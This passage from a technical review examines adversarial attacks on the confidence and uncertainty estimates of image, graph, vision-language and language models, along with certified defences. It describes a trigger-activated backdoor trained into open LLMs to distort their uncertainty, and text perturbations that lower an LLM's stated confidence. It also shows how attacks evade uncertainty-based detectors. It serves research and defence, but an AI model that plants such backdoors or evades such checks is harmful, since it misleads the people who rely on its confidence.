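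SelectiveNet adds a selector, a separate output that decides whether to accept each prediction. Training sets a target share of inputs to accept, such as 70%, and minimises the error rate among those accepted. The selector and the classifier share most of the network's layers, so a perturbation can affect both, although an attack on the softmax probabilities might not change the selector's output because the network learns it separately.

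### ACE against ensembles, dropout and SelectiveNet

Galil and El-Yaniv tested three of these methods against ACE, an attack that lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in incorrect ones without changing any labels. With dropout, accuracy still shifted by up to 0.15 percentage points, because dropout makes labels vary slightly from run to run even without an attack.

The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 on ImageNet when the attacker can't see the target's weights and computes the perturbations on other networks. It repeats some results for single softmax networks for comparison.

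| Target | Attacker's networks | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.0005$ | $\epsilon = 0.005$ | $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | ResNet50s | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 |
| Five ResNet50s | ResNet50s | 63.8 | 82.7 | 279.1 | 381.0 |
| Five ResNet50s | Other designs | 63.8 | 74.6 | 182.1 | 290.8 |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | ResNet50s | 89.7 | 104.3 | 236.9 | 317.8 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout | ResNet50s | 94.5 | 104.4 | 212.6 | 275.2 |
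| VGG16, softmax | ResNet50s | 80.5 | 93.7 | 207.8 | 298.2 |
| VGG16, dropout | ResNet50s | 86.1 | 95.0 | 188.9 | 261.1 |

The ensemble of five resists attack better than a single ResNet50 when the attacker knows the design, but its AURC still reaches 381.0, worse than the 224 that randomly ordered predictions would give. Against an attacker who used other designs, the ensemble did little better than EfficientNetB0, a single network of the same accuracy. EfficientNetB0's AURC reached 300.9 at the largest $\epsilon$ and 185.1 at 0.005 when ACE attacked it using ResNet50s. The comparison is rough because the attacker used different networks in the two cases.

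With access to the weights, ACE multiplied the AURC of ResNet50 ensembles by about eight at $\epsilon = 0.005$. For the ensemble of five, that would be an AURC of about 510, close to the worst possible value of about 559. Larger ensembles resisted the attack better, and even the smallest did better than a single network. Averaging probably cancels some of the effects that a perturbation has on only one network, but it can't cancel effects common to all of them, and networks trained on the same images tend to share weaknesses.

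Dropout gave a little protection against the attacker without access to the weights. At the largest $\epsilon$, the dropout scores of the two networks ranked predictions about as well as random, while their softmax scores ranked them worse than random. Increasing the number of passes from 10 to 30 made almost no difference. More passes reduce the random noise in the score but don't undo a shift in its average.

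Most of this protection disappeared when the attacker had the weights. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked the entropy of the averaged predictions directly, and separately attacked the ordinary softmax score with dropout turned off. For larger perturbations, the softmax attack did considerably more harm, about as much as it did to networks without Monte Carlo dropout, so an attacker doesn't need to account for the randomness.

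SelectiveNet did very badly on CIFAR-10. The test, again with access to the weights, measured the error rate among accepted inputs at the network's original coverage.

| Network | Coverage | No attack | Attack on the selector | Attack on the softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 64.8% | 0.12% | 7.47% | 7.96% |
| VGG16 | 77.8% | 0.67% | 7.72% | 8.29% |

The attacks used an $\epsilon$ of 0.005. ResNet18 misclassifies 517 of the 10,000 test images (5.17%). Without an attack, SelectiveNet accepted about 8 of those errors. Under attack, it accepted 6,480 images with an error rate of 7.96%, so it accepted about 516 of the 517 errors. The same calculation for VGG16 gives about 645 of 646. Accepting every image would have given a lower error rate than using the selector. Here too, the attack on the softmax score did more harm than the attack on the selector itself.

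### Making a model look certain about everything

ACE requires the attacker to know which predictions are wrong. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, tested attacks with the simpler aim of lowering uncertainty on every input, without constraining the label. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacks designed for this purpose didn't reduce accuracy, although some labels may still have changed.

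One attack minimises the variance between the sampled predictions. Another, the Stabilizing Attack, raises the average probability of the class already ranked first, which also brings the predictions closer together. It reduced both variance and entropy more than the variance attack did. Minimising variance can leave entropy high because the networks can give the same prediction without favouring one class. In a two-class problem, if every network gives each class a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero but the entropy is at its maximum.

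With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the attacks reduced the variance of a five-network ensemble to around $10^{-6}$. The variance of networks trained with dropout started at a similar level but fell only to around $10^{-4}$. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles are the least robust of the methods they tested and that dropout tends to be the most robust. In Galil and El-Yaniv's results with full access to the weights, however, ensembles did better than a single network and dropout hardly helped.

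Part of the disagreement comes from what the two groups measured. If an attack divided the variance of every prediction by 10,000, the model would look far too certain, but the predictions would keep their ranking by uncertainty and AURC wouldn't change. ACE targets that ranking instead. Dropout may also keep more of its variance because it draws new random networks after the attacker has finished, whereas the attacker knows all five members of the ensemble.

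However, dropout also did best in a test of ranking, so the difference in measures can't fully explain the disagreement. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the models had never seen, and rejected the most uncertain images first. Without an attack, all the methods rejected the unfamiliar images reasonably well. As the perturbations grew, the models began to reject CIFAR-10 images before the unfamiliar ones. Settling the disagreement would require running both attacks on the same networks.

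Ledda and colleagues also attacked deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which measures uncertainty as the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre. The same distances determine the label, so moving an image's features towards a wrong centre changes the label and lowers the uncertainty. Small perturbations quickly spoiled DUQ's ability to reject unfamiliar images.

In another experiment, a model labelled every pixel of a photograph. Its uncertainty along the edges of objects was hard to reduce, so the attack pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually "background". This lowered the uncertainty throughout the image but, by design, also changed labels. A doctor using such a model to outline tumours could see a confident result that misses the tumour.

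### Dirichlet models

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues attacked four Dirichlet models. They measured uncertainty with differential entropy, which is low when the Dirichlet distribution concentrates on one set of class probabilities. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) overlooks this work when it claims that only Ledda and colleagues had studied epistemic uncertainty under attack.

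The attacks either raised the score on familiar images, from CIFAR-10, or lowered it on unfamiliar ones, photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They didn't hold labels fixed. The test also differed from ACE's because it measured how well the score separated familiar from unfamiliar images, regardless of which predictions were right. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) in percent, for perturbations with an $L_2$ norm of up to 1.

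| Model | No attack | Attack on familiar images | Attack on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 17.6 | 21.8 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 17.9 | 28.0 |

A random score has an AUC-PR equal to the share of positive cases. The published figures are consistent with a test on the full 10,000 CIFAR-10 and 26,032 SVHN test images, with CIFAR-10 as the positive class. On that test, a random score would get about 28%, and the worst possible score would get 15.4%. Most of the attacked models are close to that minimum, which means they scored nearly every SVHN house number as more familiar than nearly every CIFAR-10 image.

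PostNet did much better on one set of sensor readings. When the attack targeted unfamiliar readings, its AUC-PR fell from 74.5 to 32.1 at a perturbation limit of 0.5 but rose to 99.4 at a limit of 4. PostNet estimates how densely the training data cover each region, and Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that this works better for tabular data than for images. A large enough perturbation may move the readings so far from the training data that PostNet detects them as unfamiliar.

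### Bayesian networks and selective prediction

A Bayesian model can have real protection against an attacker who wants to raise its uncertainty. In linear regression with known noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a prediction for input $x$ is

$$x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x + \sigma^2,$$

where the matrix $\Lambda$ grows with the amount of training data. Changing the input affects only the first term, which is the epistemic part. Arce and colleagues used two independent inputs with variance 1 and a noise variance of 1. They trained the model on 700 of 1,000 examples, which makes the total variance roughly $1 + \|x\|^2/701$, so an attacker would have to move the input about 26 units from the centre of the data to double it. With a dataset of only 10 examples, about 3 units would be enough. The attacks failed to raise the variance with the larger sample and partly succeeded with the smaller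 one.

More data doesn't protect a classifier in the same way, because its aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the input. An attacker can make a 3 look more like an 8 no matter how many digits the model was trained on.

Arce and colleagues therefore trained a small Bayesian network on MNIST digits with variational inference. Using full knowledge of the model, they perturbed digits to raise the entropy of its predictions, and perturbed images from notMNIST, a set of the letters A to J, to lower it. Perturbations with an $L_2$ norm of 0.5 nearly removed the difference in entropy between digits and letters. As with softmax confidence, making the model less certain was easier than making it more certain.

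The selective-prediction test mixed equal numbers of digits and letters, kept the images whose predictions had the lowest entropy, and measured accuracy on those. Every letter counts as an error, since the network can only answer with a digit. Without an attack, the filter kept mostly digits and accuracy was high. After the attack, accuracy fell sharply however many images were kept. If entropy no longer distinguishes digits from letters, about half of the kept images are letters, and accuracy can't be much above 50%. The attack could also change the predicted labels, so misclassified digits may account for some of the drop.

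Attackers with less knowledge had mixed results. In a regression task on wine quality, they could still change a Bayesian network's predictions without knowing its architecture, or with only a third of its training data. In the simple linear model, an attacker who had different training data and assumed a different prior never raised the variance.

### Does high uncertainty reveal an attack?

Some researchers use uncertainty to detect label attacks. This is reasonable because many adversarial images lie just across a decision boundary, where a model's confidence tends to be low. Such a detector could warn the user even if the attack changed the label.

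*Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) tests uncertainty estimates for a classifier of simulated images of landmines and other munitions, but reports uncertainty under attack for only one image. That image had an uncertainty score of 0.222 before the attack. PGD attacks that changed its predicted label raised the score to 2.454 at $\epsilon = 0.02$ and 5.614 at $\epsilon = 0.03$, but one-step attacks raised it only to between 0.278 and 0.555. A noisy training image that the model classified correctly scored 0.839, so a threshold low enough to catch the one-step attacks would also have rejected that image.

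The large scores under PGD are hard to interpret. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so Lekhak and colleagues probably measured the variance of the logits. Their dropout layer comes just before the final layer, so tripling its inputs multiplies the variance of the logits by nine. PGD may therefore have raised the scores partly by making the logits larger, which can also make the network more confident in the wrong label.

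None of these attacks tried to keep uncertainty low, and Lekhak and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work against every attack. Ledda and colleagues explain how an attacker can get around it. Uncertainty rises as the image approaches and crosses the decision boundary, then falls as the attack pushes it further into the wrong class. Uncertainty is therefore still high when the label first becomes wrong, but an attacker can lower it by continuing the attack. An overconfidence attack doesn't cross a boundary, so it need not pass through this stage of high uncertainty.

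According to Ledda and colleagues, Feinman and colleagues reported in 2017 that a detector based on the variance between dropout passes caught 96% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that also reduced this variance. It evaded the detector 98% of the time, though it needed a large perturbation.

Attacks that target only the predicted label can sometimes make uncertainty estimates misleading too. Kopetzki and colleagues used ordinary PGD label attacks on their Dirichlet models and tried to separate attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones by differential entropy. With equal numbers of each, a random score has an AUC-PR of 50% and the worst possible score has about 31%. PostNet reached 66.9% at an $L_2$ limit of 0.2 but only 31.2% at a limit of 4, which means it was more certain about almost all the heavily perturbed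 images than about the clean ones. The models were better at detecting weaker one-step attacks, and on the sensor readings PostNet reached 99.0% at the largest limit.

They also report that certainty no longer identified correct predictions. For PostNet, the AUC-PR on this task fell from 98.7% to 7.8% at a limit of 0.5. This drop overstates how much the ranking of predictions by certainty worsened, because the attack also made many predictions wrong. AUC-PR falls when fewer predictions are correct, even if the ranking is equally good.

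*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers much better evidence for detection, because it also tests attacks that target the detector. Its method compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. It measures how widely the images' internal features spread and how much each image's features vary under added random noise. A combined test weights the two measures according to their variability and correlation on clean data. The threshold allows false alarms on about 5% of clean batches.

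The next table gives the share of attacked batches that each test detected on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 4/255. One attacker used ordinary PGD, while the other also tried to minimise the test's statistic.

| Test | Attacker | 10 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | Ignores the test | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Targets the test | 18.6% | 41.6% | 61.4% |
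| Response to noise | Ignores the test | 48.6% | 95.8% | 100% |
| | Targets the test | 38.8% | 76.8% | 91.4% |
| Combined | Ignores the test | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Targets the test | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

The spread of features seemed to detect attacks perfectly until an attacker took it into account. The combined test held up much better, probably because a perturbation that changes the label can't easily hide both signs of the attack. Carlini and Wagner's success against dropout variance therefore doesn't show that every uncertainty signal will fail.

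Every image in those batches was adversarial. When only 10 of 50 images were adversarial, the combined test detected 35% of the batches and the test based on the spread of features detected 77.8%, even though the attacker did not try to evade either test. Zhou and colleagues also warn that harmless changes in the incoming images can cause false alarms.

Their main experiments used label attacks, so the results don't show how well the test would detect calibration attacks, which standard detectors generally find less reliably. A batch alarm also gives no information about individual images. The skin clinic could respond to an alarm by sending every patient in the batch to a doctor, but it still couldn't tell which confidence scores to believe.

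## Does the gap appear in graph, vision-language and language models?

Confidence can also change while the predicted label stays the same in models other than standard image classifiers. Attacks on graph models are the most similar to the image experiments because they change only the input and are designed to keep every predicted label fixed. The evidence on vision-language and language models is less direct because in some studies the answers change along with the confidence, and in another the attacker has to retrain the model first.

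### Changing the edges of a graph

A graph neural network classifies a node using the node's own features and those of its neighbours. In the earlier example, bank accounts are the nodes, payments are the edges, and the labels might be "fraudulent" and "legitimate". Dang and colleagues describe a fraudster who can't change details such as the account holder's age but can make payments. Payments to trusted accounts can make the model more confident in a wrong "legitimate" label. Payments to a mixture of honest and fraudulent accounts can lower its confidence in a correct "fraudulent" label from 99% to 60%, which may be too low for the bank to act on automatically.

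An image attack can change a pixel slightly, check the label and continue, but a graph attack has to add or remove a whole edge, so even its smallest change may flip the label. Gradients are also a poorer guide on graphs because they measure the effect of strengthening an edge slightly, not of adding or removing it. Dang and colleagues first adapted the underconfidence attack on images by repeatedly changing the edge with the largest predicted effect. Many of these attacks stopped before making any change, mostly on nodes with a confidence of about 0.55, where one edge was enough to flip the label.

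The improved attack moves the output towards a uniform distribution instead of closing the gap between the top two classes. Suppose two of ten classes have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the other eight have 0.0125 each. Moving a little probability from the top class to another reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This logarithm is 0.22 for the runner-up and 3.7 for each of the other eight. The attack therefore reduces the divergence most by raising the least likely classes, which makes the runner-up less likely to overtake the top class.

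The attack also estimates, for each candidate edge, how far ahead the top class would be after the change:

$$R = p_1 - p_2 + \Delta(p_1 - p_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest probabilities and $\Delta$ is the predicted effect of the edge on the difference between them. If the difference is 0.10 and an edge would reduce it by 0.15, $R$ is −0.05 and the attack avoids that edge. An edge that would reduce it by 0.04 has an $R$ of 0.06 and remains a candidate. If the label changes anyway, the attack tries to restore the original label before continuing. It also keeps several altered graphs at once, so one bad choice of edge doesn't end the search.

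The paper describes restoring the label the model originally predicted, but the published algorithm checks against the true label. On a node the model already misclassifies, this check would push the prediction towards the correct label. Unless the code differs from the published algorithm, the method is designed to preserve labels only where the model was originally correct.

In 100 attempts, the simple gradient attack succeeded 76 times and lowered confidence by 0.29 on average. The improved attack succeeded every time and lowered it by 0.36. Random changes to the target's edges also succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 0.24. An attacker who knows nothing about the model could therefore get about two-thirds of the improved attack's effect.

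### Calibration error in graph models

Dang and colleagues attacked a standard graph convolutional network on several datasets, including four in which the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. They had first calibrated it with several methods. Temperature, vector and matrix scaling adjust the logits with increasing flexibility. CaGCN uses information from neighbouring nodes, and DCGC changes the weights of the edges. The attacker had full access to the model but could change only the edges attached to the target node.

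Each cell of the table gives the ECE without an attack, after the underconfidence attack and after the overconfidence attack.

| Calibration method | Cora | CoraML | PubMed | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.045 / 0.089 / 0.070 | 0.016 / 0.069 / 0.033 | 0.055 / 0.135 / 0.062 | 0.047 / 0.100 / 0.041 |
| Vector scaling | 0.029 / 0.091 / 0.057 | 0.016 / 0.059 / 0.031 | 0.042 / 0.145 / 0.075 | 0.040 / 0.082 / 0.064 |
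| Matrix scaling | 0.052 / 0.073 / 0.066 | 0.023 / 0.049 / 0.040 | 0.010 / 0.135 / 0.042 | 0.032 / 0.086 / 0.031 |
| CaGCN | 0.019 / 0.108 / 0.053 | 0.019 / 0.095 / 0.033 | 0.130 / 0.152 / 0.088 | 0.034 / 0.113 / 0.061 |
| DCGC | 0.047 / 0.028 / 0.041 | 0.018 / 0.030 / 0.018 | 0.055 / 0.065 / 0.045 | 0.054 / 0.058 / 0.039 |

(The paper gives the values without an attack alongside the overconfidence results. Comparing them with the underconfidence results assumes that both experiments used the same models.)

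The underconfidence attack raises the error in 19 of the 20 cases. The overconfidence attack raises it in 13, so Dang and colleagues' claim that it is consistently effective is too strong. Where the overconfidence attack lowered the error, the network was probably underconfident before the attack.

DCGC has the lowest error under the underconfidence attack on all four datasets. It was also more robust than the three scaling methods as the attacker's budget grew from half to twice the average number of edges per node. Dang and colleagues conclude that calibration should take the graph into account. CaGCN also does this but has the highest error of the five methods on every dataset, so something more specific to DCGC must explain its results.

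### The theorem on accuracy and number of classes

Dang and colleagues' claim that higher accuracy and more classes make a model more vulnerable rests on a theorem. It assumes that a model with $K$ classes has accuracy $q$ of at least $1/K$, and that an attacker can move every confidence to 1 or to $1/K$ without changing a label, however many edges this takes. The theorem gives the two limits mentioned earlier:

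$$\text{ECE}_{\text{over}} = \frac{1}{K}\big[(K-2)q + 1\big], \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{under}} = q - \frac{1}{K}.$$

For a given accuracy above one half, both limits increase with the number of classes and approach $q$.

The underconfidence formula is correct for top-label ECE, but the proof starts from class-wise ECE. This measure compares the predicted probability of each class with how often that class is the true one, then averages over classes. If every probability is $1/K$ and all classes are equally common, each class's probability matches its frequency, so the class-wise error is zero and the formula is wrong for this measure.

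The overconfidence formula is wrong for class-wise ECE as well as top-label ECE. For each class $k$, the proof considers the nodes that the model assigned to other classes. It should count those whose true label is $k$, but it instead counts those that the model classified correctly. With the right count, the class-wise error is $2(1-q)/K$. With $K=10$ classes and accuracy $q=0.8$, this is 0.04, compared with 0.74 from the published formula and 0.20 for top-label ECE.

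The experiments don't show vulnerability growing with the number of classes. With temperature scaling, the ECE after the underconfidence attack was 0.135 on PubMed (3 classes), 0.089 on Cora (7 classes), 0.016 on ogbn-arxiv (40 classes) and 0.006 on Reddit (41 classes). One possible reason is that a few changed edges matter less to a node with many neighbours, as in the Reddit graph.

Another possible explanation is that the experiments also used class-wise ECE. If an attack moves a share $d$ of the probability from the predicted class to others, the gaps for all classes add up to at most about $2d$, so their average over $K$ classes is at most about $2d/K$. With the average confidence drop of 0.36 from the 100 attempts, this limit is about 0.10 for 7 classes and 0.018 for 40, close to the measured values. A calibrated model whose confidence fell by 0.36 would have a top-label ECE of about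 0.36. If this explanation is right, the table greatly understates the damage for anyone who relies on the confidence of the predicted label.

### CLIP becomes more certain when it is wrong

CLIP is a vision-language model with one network that encodes images and another that encodes text. To classify a photograph, it compares the encoded image with encoded descriptions such as "This is a photo of a dog" and applies softmax to the similarities. It can do this for classes it was not specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification.

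*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests CLIP on 16 datasets under three strong label attacks that change each pixel value by at most 1/255. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 64.45% to 3.46% under PGD and 0.51% under AutoAttack. (Another part of the paper gives 5.58% for AutoAttack, but the same figures are reported elsewhere for a different attack.) On most of the datasets, the entropy of CLIP's predictions also fell, meaning that the model was less uncertain about the attacked images, almost all of which it got wrong, than about the originals.

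The attacks changed nearly all of CLIP's right answers, and none of them targeted its confidence. The results show that CLIP can be very confident in the new, wrong label. This matters for selective prediction, because a filter that rejects high-entropy predictions would miss many of these errors. The results don't show how far an attacker could move CLIP's confidence in the fixed-label case, where the label stays the same.

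Lu and colleagues' remedy, UCAT, trains the image network further on attacked images. It treats CLIP's similarities as evidence for a Dirichlet distribution. If $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the description of class $k$, then

$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{s_k + 1}{\tau'}\right), \qquad \tau' = 0.07.$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities, whereas the Dirichlet distribution also depends on their overall level. With two classes, similarities of 0.30 and 0.23 give the same probabilities (0.73 and 0.27) as similarities of 0.20 and 0.13, but about four times as much total evidence. An attack that lowered both similarities equally would reduce the evidence without changing the softmax probabilities.

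The training loss rewards the correct label on the attacked image and penalises differences between the Dirichlet distributions for the attacked and original images. The table shows how much this adds to adversarial training, averaged over the 16 datasets.

| Training | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.45% | 0.51% |
| True labels on attacked images | 43.83% | 28.74% |
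| The same, plus matching softmax probabilities | 45.05% | 28.80% |
| The same, plus matching Dirichlet distributions (UCAT) | 54.17% | 30.58% |

UCAT's advantage is mostly on original images. Under AutoAttack, it is practically as accurate as the best existing method, TGA-ZSR, whose accuracy is 30.52% under attack but only 49.91% on original images. UCAT does badly on satellite photographs, where its accuracy under attack is 2.26%, compared with more than 11% for some other methods. Lu and colleagues explain that these images differ greatly from CLIP's original training data, so the original model gives UCAT little reliable structure to preserve.

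UCAT's effect on calibration is harder to judge. In a test with perturbations of up to 2/255, it had a lower ECE under AutoAttack than the other methods, but the paper plots these errors without giving values. The paper also reports that UCAT mostly corrects the fall in entropy under attack.

Matching the two distributions can't eliminate calibration error, though. In that test, UCAT was right on 45% of original images and 21% of attacked ones. If matching made its average confidence the same on both, its calibration errors on the two sets would add up to at least 0.24, by the bound derived for adversarial training.

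Lu and colleagues also use their Dirichlet scores to identify errors. For numerical reasons, they calculate these scores with a different temperature and transformation from those used in training. They argue that this leaves the order unchanged, which is true of the classes for a single image. But changing the temperature can reverse the order of two images, as inputs A and B showed earlier, so the AUROC values may depend on these choices.

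### Three kinds of confidence in language models

A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Researchers measure its confidence in several ways:

- Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test.
- Verbal confidence is a number that the model writes next to its answer, as in "B, 90%".
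- Agreement between samples is the share of repeated attempts that give the most common answer. If seven of ten attempts end in B, the score is 0.7.

These scores can differ for the same question. A model might give B a token probability of 0.6 and then state 90% confidence. If the model wrote only a letter each time, with ordinary random sampling, agreement across attempts would approach the token probability. But if it reasons first, attempts can follow different reasoning and reach different answers.

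Token probabilities over a fixed list of $K$ options behave like an image classifier's confidence, with the same minimum of $1/K$ for the top option. Confidence that a model states in writing has no such minimum, so a model can answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question and say it is 10% confident. Without changing any answers, an attacker could in principle push this verbal confidence down to 0 on every right answer and up to 1 on every wrong one. The ECE would then be 1, compared with $1 - q/K$ for softmax confidence, where $q$ is the model's accuracy.

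### A hidden trigger for uncertainty

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) attacked token probabilities with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger in the input. The trigger makes the model spread its probability almost evenly over the options, while its top answer is supposed to stay the same. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

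The attacker trained each model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them with the trigger. One part of the loss pulled the probabilities towards a uniform distribution on the questions with the trigger, and another trained the model to keep giving its original answers. Training can therefore produce a model with robust labels but fragile confidence, which was already possible in theory with temperature scaling.

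The attack was tested on four open models, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B. When the trigger was a short phrase, it succeeded on 97.2% of questions for Yi-34B and on all questions for the other three. Each question had six options, so a complete success would lower the confidence to about 0.17. But the success rate counts any increase in uncertainty, however small. The published rate is the lower of two, one measuring uncertainty by entropy and the other by the size of the set of answers that conformal prediction returns.

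The effect didn't always carry over to new settings. On four-option medical questions, the success rate for Mistral-7B was 57.2%, not much better than the 50% expected if the trigger raised and lowered entropy equally often. The rates for the other three models stayed high.

Zeng and colleagues check whether the trigger leaves answers unchanged by comparing accuracy with and without it. This can miss changed answers if as many become correct as become wrong. That is a particular concern here because a tiny shift can change the top answer when the options are almost tied.

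The attack also requires much more access than an image perturbation, because the attacker has to alter the model's weights before anyone uses it. It could affect someone who downloads a model from an untrustworthy source, but it doesn't show how easily a small change of wording would distort an unaltered model's token probabilities.

### Lowering the number that a model writes

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, changed only the input text. Their attacks replace words with synonyms, add typos, or swap and remove words, and keep the changes that lower the model's stated confidence. The attacks allow the model's answer to change too. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on general, medical and legal questions.

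Across 24 combinations of model, dataset and way of asking, the main synonym attack lowered average confidence by only 5.8 percentage points. It did not lower confidence on most questions, but where it did, the average drop was 18.5 points. The attack changed the answer on 22.2% of the questions the model had originally answered correctly and 34.9% of those it had answered wrongly. Random substitutions, swaps and removals lowered average confidence by 7.6 points and changed 42.0% of correct answers and 74.0% of wrong ones.

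The effect depends heavily on how the user asks the model for its confidence. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B under the main synonym attack on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The accuracies are calculated from the percentages of changed answers, which fit a test of 200 questions, and are not published figures.

| What the model writes | Accuracy before | Confidence before | Confidence after | Right answers changed |
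|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 65% | 43.2% | 26.6% | 25.4% |
| Reasoning, then answer and confidence | 54% | 92.4% | 86.4% | 15.7% |
| A confidence for each step, then overall | 72% | 83.6% | 66.2% | 22.2% |

Asking the model to reason first raised its average confidence by 49 points, a much larger shift than any attack in the table caused, while its accuracy fell. Verbal confidence was already badly calibrated before any attack, about 22 points too low with the plainest prompt and 38 points too high with reasoning. When the model reasoned first, the attack brought its confidence closer to its original accuracy.

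With the simplest prompt, the attack changed 33 of the 130 correct answers and 33 of the 70 incorrect ones. If the model still answered yes or no each time, its accuracy would have stayed at exactly 65% even though a third of its answers had changed. An evaluator who checked only accuracy would have mistaken this for the fixed-label case.

GPT-3.5-turbo looked more stable. With the simplest prompt on the same dataset, its average confidence fell only from 96.3% to 95.6%. But a model that reports about 95% confidence in nearly every answer gives users little help in finding its errors, even if that confidence barely changes under attack.

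Obadinma and Zhu report that their attacks changed up to 100% of originally correct answers. The settings with that result include Llama-3-8B with reasoning on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The percentages reported for that setting are consistent with only 7 correct answers out of 200 before the attack. Guessing would normally do far better, so a problem in reading the model's answers may have affected the result.

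### When is a change to a text small?

The image experiments limit how much each pixel value can change, for example to 8/255, which rarely alters what a picture shows. Text has no agreed equivalent. Obadinma and Zhu require the altered text to be sufficiently similar in meaning to the original, but the result depends on the similarity measure and the threshold. Removing "not" from "Which of these drugs is not safe in pregnancy?" reverses the question, so a model may be right to change its answer or its confidence. This may account for some of the answers that changed after word removals. Typing errors are easier to interpret, because a person can usually still see what the question means.

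This also makes results hard to compare between studies. Two image attacks with the same norm and limit allow the same changes, whereas two text attacks may differ in which words they can replace and how they judge similarity. The language models named here also all date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these shifts are not estimates for current systems.

More recent work treats fragility as useful information about a prediction. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, leave the text alone and switch off some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They repeat this with different heads and measure how much the resulting versions disagree:

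$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s)$$

Here $p_s$ is the distribution from version $s$, $\bar p$ is the average over all $S$ versions and $H$ is entropy. $I$ is zero when all versions give the same probabilities, however uncertain these are, just like the variance between the networks in an ensemble. The method also accounts for answers that differ in wording but agree in meaning.

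When the model had to answer from a supplied text, this score helped to predict errors even after accounting for ordinary confidence and entropy. It was most useful for predictions that were confident but fragile. Filtering these out roughly halved the error rate among answers that a confidence threshold had accepted. The score helped less when the model answered from memory. The result shows that a language model can be highly confident in answers that a modest internal disturbance would change, although the disturbance here was switching off attention heads, which is not an attack, and the changes were not chosen to do the most harm.

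## Can confidence under attack be guaranteed mathematically?

Confidence under attack can be guaranteed only in part. The experiments described so far tested particular attacks, so a method that held up might still fail against a better one. A certificate removes this doubt by proving a limit that holds for every perturbation up to a stated size. For image classifiers that average their outputs over random noise, researchers can prove that a label won't change, that a confidence score will stay within a certain range, and that the Brier score on a dataset won't exceed a certain value. For ECE, they have only an approximate limit. These guarantees weaken as the perturbation grows and are of little use at large sizes.

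### A guarantee for the label

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns an ordinary network, the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the base classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. A small perturbation barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change the label for only a limited share of them.

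Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. No perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof looks for the base classifier that a perturbation would harm most, among all those with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$. In the two-class case, this classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation. A perturbation just larger than $R$ would change its label, so the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

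For a neural network, nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit $\underline{p_A}$ for the true probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of error.
4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above 1/2, return the label with a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

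With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a lower limit of 0.99 on $p_A$, the radius is 0.58. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is only about 0.95, because no finite sample can show that $p_A$ is exactly 1. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the best $\sigma$ for each radius.

| $L_2$ radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | $\sigma$ |
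|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

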